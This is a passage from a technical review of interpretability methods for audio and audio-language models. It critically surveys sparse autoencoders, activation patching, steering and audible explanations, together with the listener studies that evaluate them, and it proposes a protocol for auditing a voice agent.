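ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the version that Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, used for music, training reduces

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term of the loss is the error in rebuilding the activations, and the second is λ times the sum of the features' values. If λ is 0.1, two active features with values of 3 and 1 and an error of 0.10 give a loss of 0.10 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.50. Ten active features with values of 0.8 each and a smaller error of 0.05 give 0.05 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.85. Training therefore favors the description with fewer features, even though it is less accurate. Many newer autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the largest features.

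In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on all 12 encoder layers of small versions of Whisper and HuBERT, a speech encoder that learns from recordings without transcripts. The training data were about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sounds. Each autoencoder has 6,144 features, about 50 of which are active at any moment.

The features are useful only if they reflect the speech model and not the random starting point of the autoencoder's training. Aparin and colleagues therefore trained a second autoencoder from a different starting point and counted a feature as stable if some feature in the other autoencoder was active on nearly the same parts of the test recordings. They report that over 50% of features were stable, but for HuBERT this holds at only two of the five layers in their main results, layer 10 (70%) and layer 12 (51%). At layer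 1, 7% were stable. At most 180 of HuBERT's 6,144 features had a counterpart in Whisper.

Another headline result, that erasing a concept requires removing 19% to 27% of the features, comes from recordings of five people saying the letters of the English alphabet. The researchers removed features in order of how well they distinguished "A" from the other letters. "A" was almost unrecognizable after they removed 1,152 features, or 19%, while the other vowels stayed recognizable until more than 27% were gone. The range therefore describes how many features can be removed to erase one letter before damaging the others, not how many must be removed to erase a typical concept. To remove accent, the researchers had to suppress about 2,000 features, or a third of the total, so an auditor is unlikely to find a single "accent feature" to switch off.

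Aparin and colleagues also changed the features while Whisper was running, which researchers call steering. They identified the 100 features that best predicted whether Whisper would treat a non-speech recording as speech, and pushed each one in the opposite direction:

$$x_{\text{steered}}=\hat x\big(f(x)+\alpha s\big)$$

Here *x̂*( ) stands for rebuilding activations from features, *s* is +1 or −1 for the chosen features and 0 for the rest, and α is the strength. The researchers counted a false detection whenever Whisper gave a non-speech recording a probability below 0.5 of containing no speech. With α at 1, the false detection rate, averaged over three collections of recordings, fell from 37% to about 11%, which is the 70% cut reported in the paper's abstract. The word error rate on clear speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. With α at 3, false detections nearly vanished, but the word error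 rate reached 98.4%. The researchers did not count invented words, so the number of false transcripts may have fallen by more or less than 70%.

Faisal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to steer the judgements of emotion and gender made by Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model. Raising features linked to happiness changed the answer to "happy" for 75% of neutral recordings and 68% of sad ones, compared with 13% and 8% when they changed single units directly. Steering from happy to angry worked less often, at 47%, which they attribute to a shortage of angry recordings. These results show that the features can control the answer, but not how much they contribute to it when nobody changes them.

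### How features get their names

An autoencoder produces numbered features, and somebody has to give them names. Faisal and colleagues automated this for Qwen2-Audio. For each feature, they ranked clips by

$$r=\mu\cdot c$$

where μ is the feature's average activation over the clip and *c* is the share of the clip during which it is active. Another audio-language model captioned the top four clips, and a text model summarized what the captions had in common. For 50 randomly chosen concepts, expert listeners rated how well the names fitted and gave an average of 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names of single units.

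A feature can get the wrong name because of how the clips are chosen. If a feature reaches a level of 5 during a tenth of one clip, μ is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, so the clip scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A clip in which the feature stays at 1 for 80% of the time scores 0.64. This ranking suits a feature for steady rain, but for a feature that responds to the burst of a /t/, it may select clips with some weakly related continuous sound. The experts listened to the same top clips, so their ratings wouldn't reveal the mistake.

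The captioning model can also introduce errors because it can only describe what it has learned to recognize. Aparin and colleagues found a feature that responds to the syllable "ba", but their pipeline named it "a man is speaking". Their captioning model was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds. A check can also share a weakness with the method it tests. Faisal and colleagues used CLAP, a model that matches sounds with text, both to select the most coherent features and to score their names. If CLAP treats two different sounds as similar, a feature that mixes them could pass both steps.

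Researchers can also study a model's features using acoustic measurements instead of captions. Paek and colleagues trained linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and brightness from the features of several music models. The probes predicted pitch correctly 75% to 87% of the time, but brightness, the study's measure of timbre, only 17% to 46%. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* turns measurements into words, tagging a clip as "loud" if its signal energy is in the top quarter. The paper calls such tags proxy labels, since signal energy is not the same as loudness to a listener.

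Aparin and colleagues used transcripts aligned with the audio to name features. They named a feature after a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the moments when the feature was active. With these names, they identified the phoneme correctly in 92% of moments for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. But this test is lenient, because a moment counted as correct if any active feature had the right name, and dozens can be active at once.

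Even when a feature is measured accurately, it can be unclear what it represents. In Peng and Nuchged's study, features that pushed two models towards an emotion often tracked the loudness of the recording, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.73 on one collection of acted speech. Such a feature might represent anger or just loudness. One could test this by playing the model calm speech at a high volume.

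### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, used it to find where information from the sound reaches the text. They asked five models about the animal, emotion, gender or language in a recording and proceeded as follows:

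1. In the clean run, the model receives the recording and the question. The researchers store its activations and the probability *P*<sub>clean</sub> of the correct answer.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives silence of the same length and the same question, which gives *P*<sub>corrupted</sub>.
3. In the patched run, it again receives silence, but at one layer the researchers replace the activations at some text positions with those from the clean run. The later layers continue from there and give *P*<sub>patched</sub>.

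The recovery rate is then

$$RR=\frac{P_{\text{patched}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the probability is 0.80 with the recording, 0.30 with silence and 0.70 after patching, the recovery rate is 0.8. Chen and colleagues left out recordings that the model got wrong with the sound or right without it, so their results cover only cases where the model needed the sound to answer correctly.

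When all text positions were patched at one layer, recovery in the DeSTA models rose gradually from layer to layer and leveled off after layer 15. The two Qwen models showed almost no recovery until the last third of their layers, while Voxtral recovered early. The text positions in the Qwen models therefore seem to receive the answer from the audio positions late. Patching one position at a time worked best at the last position, partly because the model computes its answer there, so patching it at the final layer necessarily restores the answer. A smaller effect at the words for the answer options is more informative, because it suggests that these words prompt some models to collect matching information from the audio.

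Fan and colleagues patched the audio positions of Qwen3-Omni on ten clips for which the model answered correctly only with sound. Restoring the early layers recovered the correct answer for all ten clips, restoring the middle layers for nine, and restoring only the late layers for none. The text positions had apparently received the necessary audio information before the late layers. The researchers caution that an early patch also affects every later layer, so the result only roughly locates this transfer.

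### Choosing the other recording

The result of patching depends on what the corrupted run contains. Chen and colleagues defend silence as a neutral baseline because it removes all acoustic information and keeps the number of positions the same. But silence is still an input, and models with Whisper-based encoders can output words when nobody is talking. Because silence removes the words, the speaker and the emotion together, patching against it can show that some information from the sound arrived, but not which of these properties it came from.

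Glazer and colleagues synthesized 700 sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would make more sense. Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 cases. Mixing activations from white noise into parts of the network restored the spoken word in 136 of these, and changing the encoder alone was enough in 130. The researchers conclude that the encoder already contains expectations about meaning. However, they tried every component and appear to have counted a case as restored if any one of them worked, so some successes could be accidental.

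In another experiment, they took 102 recordings that tended to make Whisper repeat itself and patched in activations from a recording that did not. Replacing the output of one layer's cross-attention, which connects the decoder to the audio, stopped 76% of the repetitions. Changing just one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads stopped 78.1%. The test contained only recordings prone to repetition, so it doesn't show whether the same change would harm ordinary transcripts.

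A second recording that differs in only one respect gives the most specific result. To study accent, for example, one would use the same sentence spoken in two accents. But two speakers rarely take the same amount of time to say a sentence, so the audio positions don't line up. Peng and Nuchged avoided this problem by patching only the last position, which comes after both the recording and the question.

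### When text and sound disagree

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied why audio-language models often follow text over sound, using pairs of recordings and texts that differ in a single fact. For example, the recording might mention open stations while the text mentions closed ones. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came after the audio, but only about half the time when the text came first. Ultravox, the other model, followed the text more often than the audio in both orders.

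To find the parts of the network responsible, Cho and colleagues needed a shortcut, because patching every component separately would take too long. They estimated the effect of patching a component *v* from gradients:

$$S(v)=\big(a_v^{\text{clean}}-a_v^{\text{changed}}\big)^{\!\top}\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_{a_v}F(\tilde e_k)$$

The first factor is the difference between the component's activations for the original and the changed fact. The second is the gradient of the score *F*, which measures the model's preference for the right answer, averaged over *K* = 5 steps between the two inputs. The method combines patching with the idea behind integrated gradients. The researchers call the highest-scoring components a circuit. In Qwen2-Audio, 20% of the components recovered at least 80% of the performance.

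Cho and colleagues then replaced the text circuit's activations with average values. When the text and audio conflicted over an adjective, this raised Qwen2-Audio's rate of following the audio from 33% to 82%. Disabling the audio circuit instead lowered it to 13%. They conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. The result shows that the information from the audio was still available, but it doesn't establish suppression. The model had to pick one of two answers, so if text and audio only compete, weakening the text would also make the model follow the audio more often.

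A gentler intervention, back-patching, copies activations at the audio positions from a late layer into an earlier one. Averaged over eight languages and four kinds of conflict, it raised the rate at which Qwen2-Audio followed the audio from about 30% to 46%, and the rate for Ultravox from 41% to 48%. Cho and colleagues tested only spoken words, leaving emotion, prosody and speaker identity to future work.

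Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, looked for attention heads that indicate whether a model is using the sound. For each of 1,024 heads, they measured how much of the last position's attention went to the audio and correlated this with whether the answer was correct. They called the 20 heads with the strongest correlations audio specialists. The name is somewhat misleading because the selection ignores the sign of the correlation, so a head that attends less to the audio when the model is right could also qualify.

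The researchers used these heads to choose which layers to use for steering. For each question they ran the model once with the recording and once with silence, and added the difference, multiplied by a strength β, to the model's final activations:

$$h^{*}=h^{\text{audio}}_{\text{final}}+\beta\sum_{\ell}w_\ell\big(h^{\text{audio}}_\ell-h^{\text{silence}}_\ell\big)$$

The weight *w*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the share of the selected heads in layer ℓ. On 1,000 test questions about speech, music and other sounds, accuracy rose from 49.20% to 57.25% for Qwen2-Audio and from 64.50% to 69.40% for a related model. Choosing layers from 20 random heads added only about 2 points. Since the method uses no information about the test answers, the gain suggests that both models normally rely too little on the sound.

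### Represented but Ignored

Peng and Nuchged's study goes furthest in separating what a model encodes from what it uses. They tested four audio-language models on prosody, the melody, timing and loudness of speech. Each set of recordings used the same or nearly the same words, so only the delivery distinguished a question from a statement, or a happy sentence from a sad, angry or neutral one. If a model labels a question as a statement, the audio encoder may have lost the intonation, the language model may have misrepresented it, or the language model may have represented it correctly but given an answer that doesn't reflect it.

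The first probes used the output that each encoder passes to the language model. In three models with Whisper-type encoders, the probes correctly identified which of four emotions was present in 69% to 92% of recordings, well above the results for random weights. Phi-4, which has a different kind of encoder, preserved intonation but lost much of the emotion.

They then applied the logit lens to the last position and compared the scores of words such as "question" and "statement". They measured how well these scores separate the recordings by the probability that a randomly chosen question scores higher than a randomly chosen statement, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability was at least 0.81 in 8 of the 11 combinations of model and test.

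Finally, they measured how far the sound influenced the answers. They compared recall, the share of recordings of a given kind that the model labels correctly, under three conditions: the transcript alone, the recording, and the transcript with a written note about the delivery. The share of the possible improvement that the recording achieves is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{R_{\text{recording}}-R_{\text{transcript}}}{R_{\text{note}}-R_{\text{transcript}}}$$

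If recall is 0.30 for the transcript, 0.50 for the recording and 0.90 with the note, recovery is 33%.

| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% (weakly encoded) |
| Phi-4 | 31% | 23% (weakly encoded) | 16% (weakly encoded) |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | left out | 59% |

CREMA-D and VESUS are collections of acted speech, and the researchers left out one combination because the model had trained on those recordings. In seven of the 11 cases, the researchers could read the right category with the lens, but the model's answers reflected it only partly or not at all. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio's internal states separated questions from statements perfectly, yet it answered "statement" every time unless the text contained the note.

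The evidence is weaker for intonation in the other three models. A second measure gave only 0.23 to 0.41 bits of usable information out of a possible 1, and for Audio Flamingo 3 the margin of error included zero. The test also used only three pairs of sentences. In one pair, the statement begins with "We" and the question with "You", so the words alone could help separate them.

To test whether the internal states affect the answers, Peng and Nuchged averaged the activations for each of two categories, such as angry and neutral. They then added the difference to the last position at the layer where the lens worked best:

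$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-})$$

The answers shifted in the expected direction in all 18 combinations the researchers tried. The share of angry CREMA-D recordings that Qwen2.5-Omni called angry rose from 37% to 100%. But a model that always answers "angry" would also reach 100%, and strong enough steering also changed the answers for some recordings from the opposite category. The researchers therefore describe steering as pushing the model towards one answer, not repairing its judgement.

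Patching in the activations of a real recording with the opposite emotion gave similar results. In Qwen2.5-Omni, replacing the state from a sad VESUS recording with the state from a happy one multiplied the odds of "happy" by about 2.5. But this is weaker evidence the closer the patched layer is to the output, because patching there mostly swaps one recording's ordinary answer scores for the other's. The lens worked best in the late layers, and for DeSTA2.5-Audio on VESUS it worked best at the last of the 32 layers.

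The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders at these layers and adjusted only the features with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Adjusting 33 to 102 features, at most 0.5% of the total, produced the desired answer in 17 of 18 combinations. In AudioSAE, by contrast, erasing "A" took 1,152 features. The models and tasks differ, but steering an answer may also be easier than completely removing a property that a network stores in many places.

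"Ignored" may be too strong for some of these cases. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering "question" are −1 for every question and −3 for every statement. The lens separates the two perfectly, but the model always answers "statement" because both values are negative. The intonation affects its scores, but not enough to overcome a bias toward "statement". Adding 2 to every score would correct all the answers, whereas a model that gave intonation no weight would need a different remedy. Peng and Nuchged also acknowledge that a model that systematically gives prosody less weight than words would produce the same pattern in their comparison of transcript, recording and note.

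### What an auditor would need

All these methods need the model's weights or at least its activations, which companies that sell voice agents through an online interface don't usually provide. Testing an open model is a poor substitute, because HuBERT and Whisper shared few features, and Chen and colleagues found that model families combine sound and text at very different depths.

An auditor with access to a model's activations could study the accent effect by asking the same question in two cloned voices with different accents and patching activations from one run into the other. If the less helpful answer improved, the patched activations would contain something that affects helpfulness. To attribute the improvement to accent, the auditor would have to repeat the test with several speakers of each accent. A probe for accent could not replace this experiment, because it would show only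 that the activations contain information about accent.

None of these studies measured the helpfulness of open-ended replies. Most used short questions with a few possible answers, where a shift in the probability of one word is easy to measure. A less helpful reply may instead differ slightly in hundreds of words, and patching only the position before the first differing word might miss the cause. Peng and Nuchged excluded models that generate speech, so it is unclear whether their results apply to speech-to-speech agents.

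## Explanations presented as sound, and what listeners make of them

Few people can read a highlighted spectrogram, so several researchers present explanations as sound, but they use the term "audible explanation" for two things. In playback, software plays the part of the recording that supposedly drove the output. In sonification, software turns numbers such as relevance or confidence into the pitch, loudness or timbre of a new sound. If a hum on the line made a voice agent's answer vague, a listener would hear the hum itself in playback. In sonification, the listener might hear a tone that rises whenever the hum affects the answer, and would have to learn what the tone means.

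### The case for sound

Schuller, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) argued for audible explanations in *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that people already explain sounds with sounds, for example by imitating someone's voice to show why they thought that person was sad. Sound can also reach drivers or surgeons whose eyes are busy, and people with impaired vision. Even visually impaired people who can see a picture may have trouble using it. *See What I Mean?* (2025) found that the choice of colors in a heatmap significantly affected how visually impaired users worked with it.

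Schuller and colleagues present a proposal without an experiment, and they list the lack of a benchmark for comparing audible with visual explanations among the risks. They also claim, without citing evidence, that people understand large amounts of information better by ear than by eye. In *Open Your Ears and Take a Look*, a survey of 57 publications, Enge, Elmquist and colleagues (2024) report a more modest result from an older study, in which scatter plots presented as sound worked about as well as visual ones.

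Progress since then has been slow. A 2024 review by Akman and Schuller, *Audio Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that most methods produced pictures or text. In 2026, *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* still described many explanations of audio models as visual or numerical.

### Turning scores into tones

Enge and colleagues use a definition of sonification by the researcher Hermann. The sound must reflect objective properties of the data, a precise rule must produce it, the same data must always give the same sound, and the system must also work with other data. The most common technique is parameter mapping, which assigns data values to properties of a sound. For a saliency map over time, one could play a tone with the frequency

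$$f(t)=220\cdot 2^{\,2r(t)}\ \text{Hz}$$

where *r(t)* is the relevance at time *t* on a scale from 0 to 1. The tone would be at 220 Hz for irrelevant moments, 440 Hz for a relevance of 0.5 and 880 Hz for the most relevant moments.

This mapping would be easy to compute but awkward to use. A tone played over the recording could mask the sound it refers to, and a tone played afterwards would require the listener to remember what happened when. The mapping also gives only one number at a time, so it can't show whether the relevance belonged to the hum or to a vowel. Enge and colleagues cite evidence that people can follow at least three simultaneous streams of sound, which might allow a separate tone for each of a few frequency bands but would not allow one for each of 80 mel bands.

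Sonification has worked well for some other data. According to *Perceiving Slope and Acceleration* (2025), people without medical training accurately detected epileptic seizures by listening to brain recordings converted to sound. Detecting seizures by eye takes an expert. These listeners had to recognize one kind of pattern, but someone listening to an explanation would also have to connect the pattern with a second sound.

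A model's confidence may be easier to convey, because one value can cover a whole answer. In *Sounds Uncertain* (2026), participants designed sounds that felt uncertain or neutral to accompany a chart of past and predicted temperatures. The study produced hypotheses about suitable sounds for later work to test.

### Spoken explanations

An audible explanation can also be a spoken sentence, such as "the model reacted to the background noise". Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) compared spoken with written explanations in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability*, but they used a simulation with no human participants. They generated 360 artificial samples, 30 for each combination of two formats, three styles and two subject areas, and calculated comprehension and trust from formulas. Text gave more retained information per unit of mental effort. Voice gave a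 lower trust calibration error, defined as

$$\mathrm{TCE}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|T-Q|\,\big]$$

where *T* is the user's trust and *Q* the probability that the model is right.

These results follow from what the simulation assumes about people. If *Q* is 0.7 and a voice raises trust by 0.2, the error disappears for users whose trust started at 0.5, but rises from 0 to 0.2 for users who started at 0.7. Only an experiment can determine real users' initial trust and how much a voice changes it.

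*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (2024), an experiment with 375 people, found that text and audio explanations were better than graphics at helping people judge whether statements were credible. This supports presenting explanations as audio in general, but because the task was judging statements, it doesn't show that hearing part of a recording helps someone understand an audio model.

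### Playing back the relevant moments

Any method that plays back part of a recording must first divide the sound into units, the simplest of which is a moment in time. Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) provided a basis for this in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, which introduced AudioMNIST, a collection of 30,000 recordings of digits spoken by 60 people. They trained networks to recognize the digit or the speaker's gender from either the spectrogram or the waveform, and explained the decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation.

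For gender, the maps over the spectrogram highlighted mainly low frequencies, which suggested that the network used the pitch of the voice. To test this, Becker and colleagues stretched or compressed the frequency axis so that male voices had roughly the pitch of female ones and vice versa. The network's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 20.3%, so it now usually gave the opposite gender. This is strong evidence that the network used something the change affected, but it doesn't show that the network relied on pitch specifically, because rescaling the axis also moves the formants, which also differ between male and female voices.

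The waveform maps were harder to interpret, but they did identify samples that mattered. Setting the 1% most relevant samples to zero reduced accuracy on digits from 92.5% to 77%. Removing the 1% with the largest values reduced it to 85%, and removing 1% at random barely affected it.

In a 2023 version of the paper, retitled *AudioMNIST*, Becker and colleagues added audible heatmaps, which present the relevance scores as sound. They reported that people in a user study found these more interpretable than visual heatmaps. This is the most direct support for Schuller and colleagues' claim that audible explanations suit audio models, though it concerns how easy a map is to understand, not how faithful it is.

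The way software applies the scores affects what people hear. Suppose it multiplies every sample by its relevance. Becker and colleagues found that mainly samples with large values were relevant, so imagine that relevance is proportional to the square of the sample's value. For a pure tone, cos θ, the result is

$$\cos\theta\cdot\cos^2\theta=\tfrac34\cos\theta+\tfrac14\cos 3\theta$$

If the tone is at 200 Hz, the listener also hears a tone at 600 Hz that was not in the recording, 9.5 dB weaker. Averaging the relevance over a few hundredths of a second before multiplying largely avoids this, because the volume then changes slowly. Either way, everything that sounds at a relevant moment becomes louder together. The method assumes that sounds don't overlap, so it can't separate a voice from a hum underneath it.

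### Playing back separated sources

*audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) uses whole sound sources as its units. Source separation software first splits a piece of music into tracks such as vocals, drums, bass and piano. audioLIME then cuts each track into stretches of time, so four tracks and three stretches give 12 components. It switches these on and off in many combinations, gives each mixture to the model and fits LIME's linear formula to the outputs. The listener then hears the components with the largest weights.

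The researchers tested this with 100 songs on two networks that assign tags such as "rock" to music. A network produced the original tag more often when it received only the highest-ranked components than when it received random ones or those chosen by SLIME, an older method that cuts the spectrogram into rectangles. In one example, the top three components for the tag "female vocalist" all contained a woman singing. In another, the explanation for "rock" consisted of drums and a distorted guitar.

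Haunschmid and colleagues conclude from such examples that the network has learned the right concepts. But the examples show only that the network needed something in the vocal track, and listeners assume it was the woman's voice. The track also contains other things the network could have used, such as the melody, the words and the echo added in the studio.

Separated sources have two advantages over saliency maps. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) points out that they allow one spectrogram cell to belong to several sounds. The sources are also the same for every recording, so researchers can count how often each one matters across a dataset. With a separator that distinguishes speech from background noise, an auditor could count how many of a thousand vague answers depended on the background.

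With audioLIME, someone must name the relevant sources in advance and train a separator to find them. Haunschmid and colleagues acknowledge that separators handle only a few types of source and can introduce artifacts. If part of the hum leaks into the speech track, the method may attribute the hum's effect to the voice. The caller's voice also remains a single source, so an auditor can't use audioLIME to learn whether the accent or the hesitations mattered.

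### Playing back learned components

Listen to Interpret, the method by Parekh and colleagues, learns its units from recordings. It uses non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a spectrogram *X* as the product of two tables without negative numbers:

$$X\approx WH$$

Each column of *W* is a spectral pattern, a fixed set of strengths for all frequencies. The matching row of *H* gives the level of that pattern at each moment. Parekh and colleagues learned 100 patterns from a collection of everyday sounds and 80 from recordings of city noise. To extract the sound of pattern *k*, software gives it a share of every cell:

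$$X_k=\frac{w_k h_k}{WH}\odot X$$

Each pattern receives a share of each cell's value in proportion to its contribution to that cell. If two patterns contribute 3 and 1, the first receives three quarters of the value and the second one quarter. Overlapping sounds can therefore share a cell, as they do in audioLIME.

To find out which patterns matter, a second network calculates *H* from the classifier's hidden layers. Training requires *WH* to resemble the original spectrogram, and also requires a simple calculation on *H* to reproduce the classifier's output. In that calculation, the relevance of pattern *k* for a class is

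$$r_k=\frac{z_k\theta_k}{\max_l|z_l\theta_l|}$$

where *z*<sub>k</sub> is the pattern's level combined over time and θ<sub>k</sub> is its weight for the class. Products of 4, 2 and 0.3 give relevances of 1, 0.5 and 0.075. With a threshold of 0.1, the listener hears the first two patterns.

The factorization assumes that a sound keeps the same spectrum while its level rises and falls. A steady hum fits this assumption well, but a siren or a voice changes pitch, so it needs many spectral patterns, and the method may classify some of them as relevant and others not. The listener could then hear disconnected pieces of a single voice.

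Another weakness is that the relevance scores describe the second network's imitation of the classifier. On everyday sounds, the two agreed on the most likely class only 65.7% of the time. Removing the selected patterns reduced the classifier's own confidence by a median of 0.113 at the lowest threshold, compared with less than 0.0001 for random patterns. So the method finds sound that affects the classifier, but it may miss much of what the classifier uses.

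### Ratings from listeners who knew the answer

Parekh and colleagues asked 15 people to compare Listen to Interpret with SLIME on recordings of New York street noise. Each person heard ten recordings, saw the class the classifier had predicted for each, and rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation corresponded to the part of the recording associated with that class. Listen to Interpret scored significantly higher for music and dogs, and SLIME did for the impact of machinery. Participants showed no clear preference for most other classes.

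Paissan and colleagues asked 15 people almost the same question about L-MAC, which uses a trained decoder to select parts of the spectrogram, but also told them to consider sound quality. Each person heard nine recordings, four from the Listen to Interpret website and five new mixtures of two sounds. As before, they saw the predicted class. The table also gives input fidelity, the share of similar mixtures for which the classifier kept its answer when it received only the explanation.

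| Method | Rating, website examples | Rating, new mixtures | Input fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen to Interpret | 55.1 | 50.8 | 0.35 |
| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 | 0.81 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 59.8 | 66.7 | 0.70 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned more selectively | 63.7 | 67.2 | 0.74 |

L-MAC was clearly ahead on the new mixtures. Its 4-point lead on the website examples is small for a test with 15 people and four recordings, though Listen to Interpret's developers had chosen those examples to show their own method.

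Fine-tuning, the optional second stage of L-MAC's training, raised the ratings in both columns but lowered input fidelity and most of the other removal scores. The version that listeners liked best was less faithful by these measures than the one they liked least, so someone who chose a version for an audit by listening would have picked the wrong one.

Much of this comes from the question listeners were asked. A listener who sees the word "dog" and hears a clean, complete bark will give a high rating, even if the classifier reacted only to the first few milliseconds of it. So a method scores well by separating the bark from the rest of the recording. Parekh and colleagues also chose only recordings in which the predicted class was correct and audible, so their results don't cover the mistakes that an auditor most needs to understand.

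### Comparing one emotion with another

Zhang and Lim (2022) gave listeners a harder task in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*. They compared three kinds of explanation for a network that recognizes eight emotions in short acted sentences. The first was a saliency map, drawn as a colored bar above the words. The second was a counterfactual, a recording of the same actor saying the same sentence with a different emotion. The third was a set of cues that described in words how the two recordings differed, for example in loudness, pitch or speaking rate.

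Zhang and Lim had planned to synthesize the counterfactuals by changing the emotion of the original recording. But a classifier recognized the intended emotion in only 30.7% of the results, so they used real recordings of the actors instead.

The researchers recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who never played a recording. Each person received one of five combinations of explanations and practiced on eight recordings, seeing the correct emotion after each one. They then labeled 16 more recordings without seeing the network's prediction. The researchers measured how much confidence people placed in the correct emotion and required *p* < 0.005 for statistical significance because they made many comparisons.

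| Explanation | Effect on labeling compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Saliency bar | No significant improvement |
| Counterfactual recordings | Improvement short of the threshold (*p* = 0.016) |
| Counterfactuals and cues | Significant improvement (*p* = 0.0007) |
| All three | No significant improvement |

People rated all three together as more helpful than no explanation, but their labels did not improve significantly. Zhang and Lim suspect that the extra information confused or distracted participants. In a separate study with 14 people who thought aloud, one participant made the plausible mistake of thinking the colored bar showed changes in the speaker's tone.

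The counterfactuals probably succeeded more because listeners could recognize emotions than because they learned how the network worked. The researchers used only recordings that the network had labeled correctly, so anyone who recognized the actor's emotion also matched the network's answer. One participant described narrowing down the possible emotions, listening to the examples and choosing the best match. That strategy would work just as well if the network had recognized the emotion from a click in the recording.

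The comparison also doesn't test sound against pictures, because the saliency bar and the counterfactuals contained different information. It does suggest that a second recording, with a few words about the difference, is easier to use than a mark on the first one. An auditor could apply this to the voice agent by playing two calls that differ in one property, together with the agent's answers to both, so that the explanation consists of the agent's actual behavior.

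### What listeners may mishear

Cutting a spectrogram into pieces can create sounds that weren't in the recording. A time-frequency mask that keeps a single isolated cell produces a beep as long as the window, for example 25 milliseconds. Many such cells produce a watery warble that speech engineers call musical noise. A reviewer who hears it might conclude that the model had reacted to a strange electronic sound on the line.

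The model may also have received something slightly different from what the listener hears. L-MAC's classifier works from a masked spectrogram, which usually matches no recording exactly, while the listener hears a waveform rebuilt from it. A simple precaution is to run the model on the audio file that people will hear and check that its output stays the same. AudioLIME is less prone to this problem because it tests the model on remixed audio.

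Listeners may also restore a speech sound that the excerpt lacks, or hear what a label tells them to expect. An excerpt with a few harmonics and some noise could pass for an alarm or a crying baby, depending on the label on the screen. Praher and colleagues describe the same problem with visual explanations, which researchers often accept because the highlighted parts look relevant to them. An auditor can reduce the label's influence by asking reviewers to write down what they hear before revealing the model's output. If several reviewers independently write "hum", that is better evidence than their agreement after someone has suggested it.

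Listening also takes time, because a reviewer can glance over dozens of saliency maps in a few minutes but has to hear sounds one after another. Playing 1,000 three-minute calls and an explanation of equal length for each would take 100 hours. Zhang and Lim found no significant difference in the time people needed per recording, which averaged 21.0 seconds without an explanation and 26.1 seconds with all three explanations, but their recordings lasted only about three seconds. For long calls, software could play just the highlighted moments with a second or two of context, but this might omit something the reviewer needed to hear.

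An explanation that exists only as sound excludes deaf reviewers and may be unreliable for people with partial hearing loss, who might miss a faint high-frequency hiss. Deaf people who use a voice agent through captions or a relay service also have a right to know why it answered as it did. A written description such as "steady hum at 100 Hz, present throughout the call" would help these reviewers and users. For speech, the description could follow Zhang and Lim's cues and say that one voice is louder or slower than another. Someone has to check such descriptions against measurements, since a person or captioning model that misidentifies a sound will pass the mistake on.

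### Testing whether listeners can predict the model

Testing whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next is more demanding than asking them to rate it. Suppose a voice agent gives vague answers when there is a hum on the line, but in real calls the hum mostly occurs with callers who have a particular accent. If the two coincide in 90% of calls, a listener who wrongly blames the accent will still predict 90% of the answers correctly. The test therefore needs to include calls with only the hum or only the accent.

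An auditor could set it up as follows:

1. Record the same questions in several voices with and without the accent, and make a copy of each recording with an added hum. Submit every version to the agent several times and note whether most of its answers are vague.
2. Let each listener study 16 calls and the agent's answers. In these calls, the accent and the hum always occur together, so the answers alone don't reveal which one matters.
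3. Give one group no explanation and a second group the excerpts chosen by the explanation method. Give a third group random excerpts of the same length and loudness, and a fourth a saliency map of each call.
4. Play 24 new calls to everyone, six for each combination of accent and hum, and ask whether the agent's answer will be vague. Provide no explanations or answers at this stage.

In the new calls, someone who blames the accent is right about the six calls with both properties and the six with neither, but wrong about the other 12, so they score 50%, the same as guessing. Someone who has learned from the excerpts that the hum matters can score 100% if the agent behaves consistently.

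Withholding explanations in the last step matters because an excerpt can give away the answer. L-MAC, for example, selects sound that makes the classifier confident in its prediction, so a listener could answer by naming the sound in the excerpt. Withholding the agent's answers also matters, because Zhang and Lim found in a pilot study that people who saw the network's prediction sometimes copied it and ignored the explanation.

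The number of listeners depends on how much their scores vary. If they get about 65% of the 24 predictions right on average, chance alone gives a variance of 0.65 × 0.35 / 24 ≈ 0.0095. Suppose differences in skill add another 0.01. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% level, the auditor needs roughly

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.0195}{0.10^2}\approx 31$$

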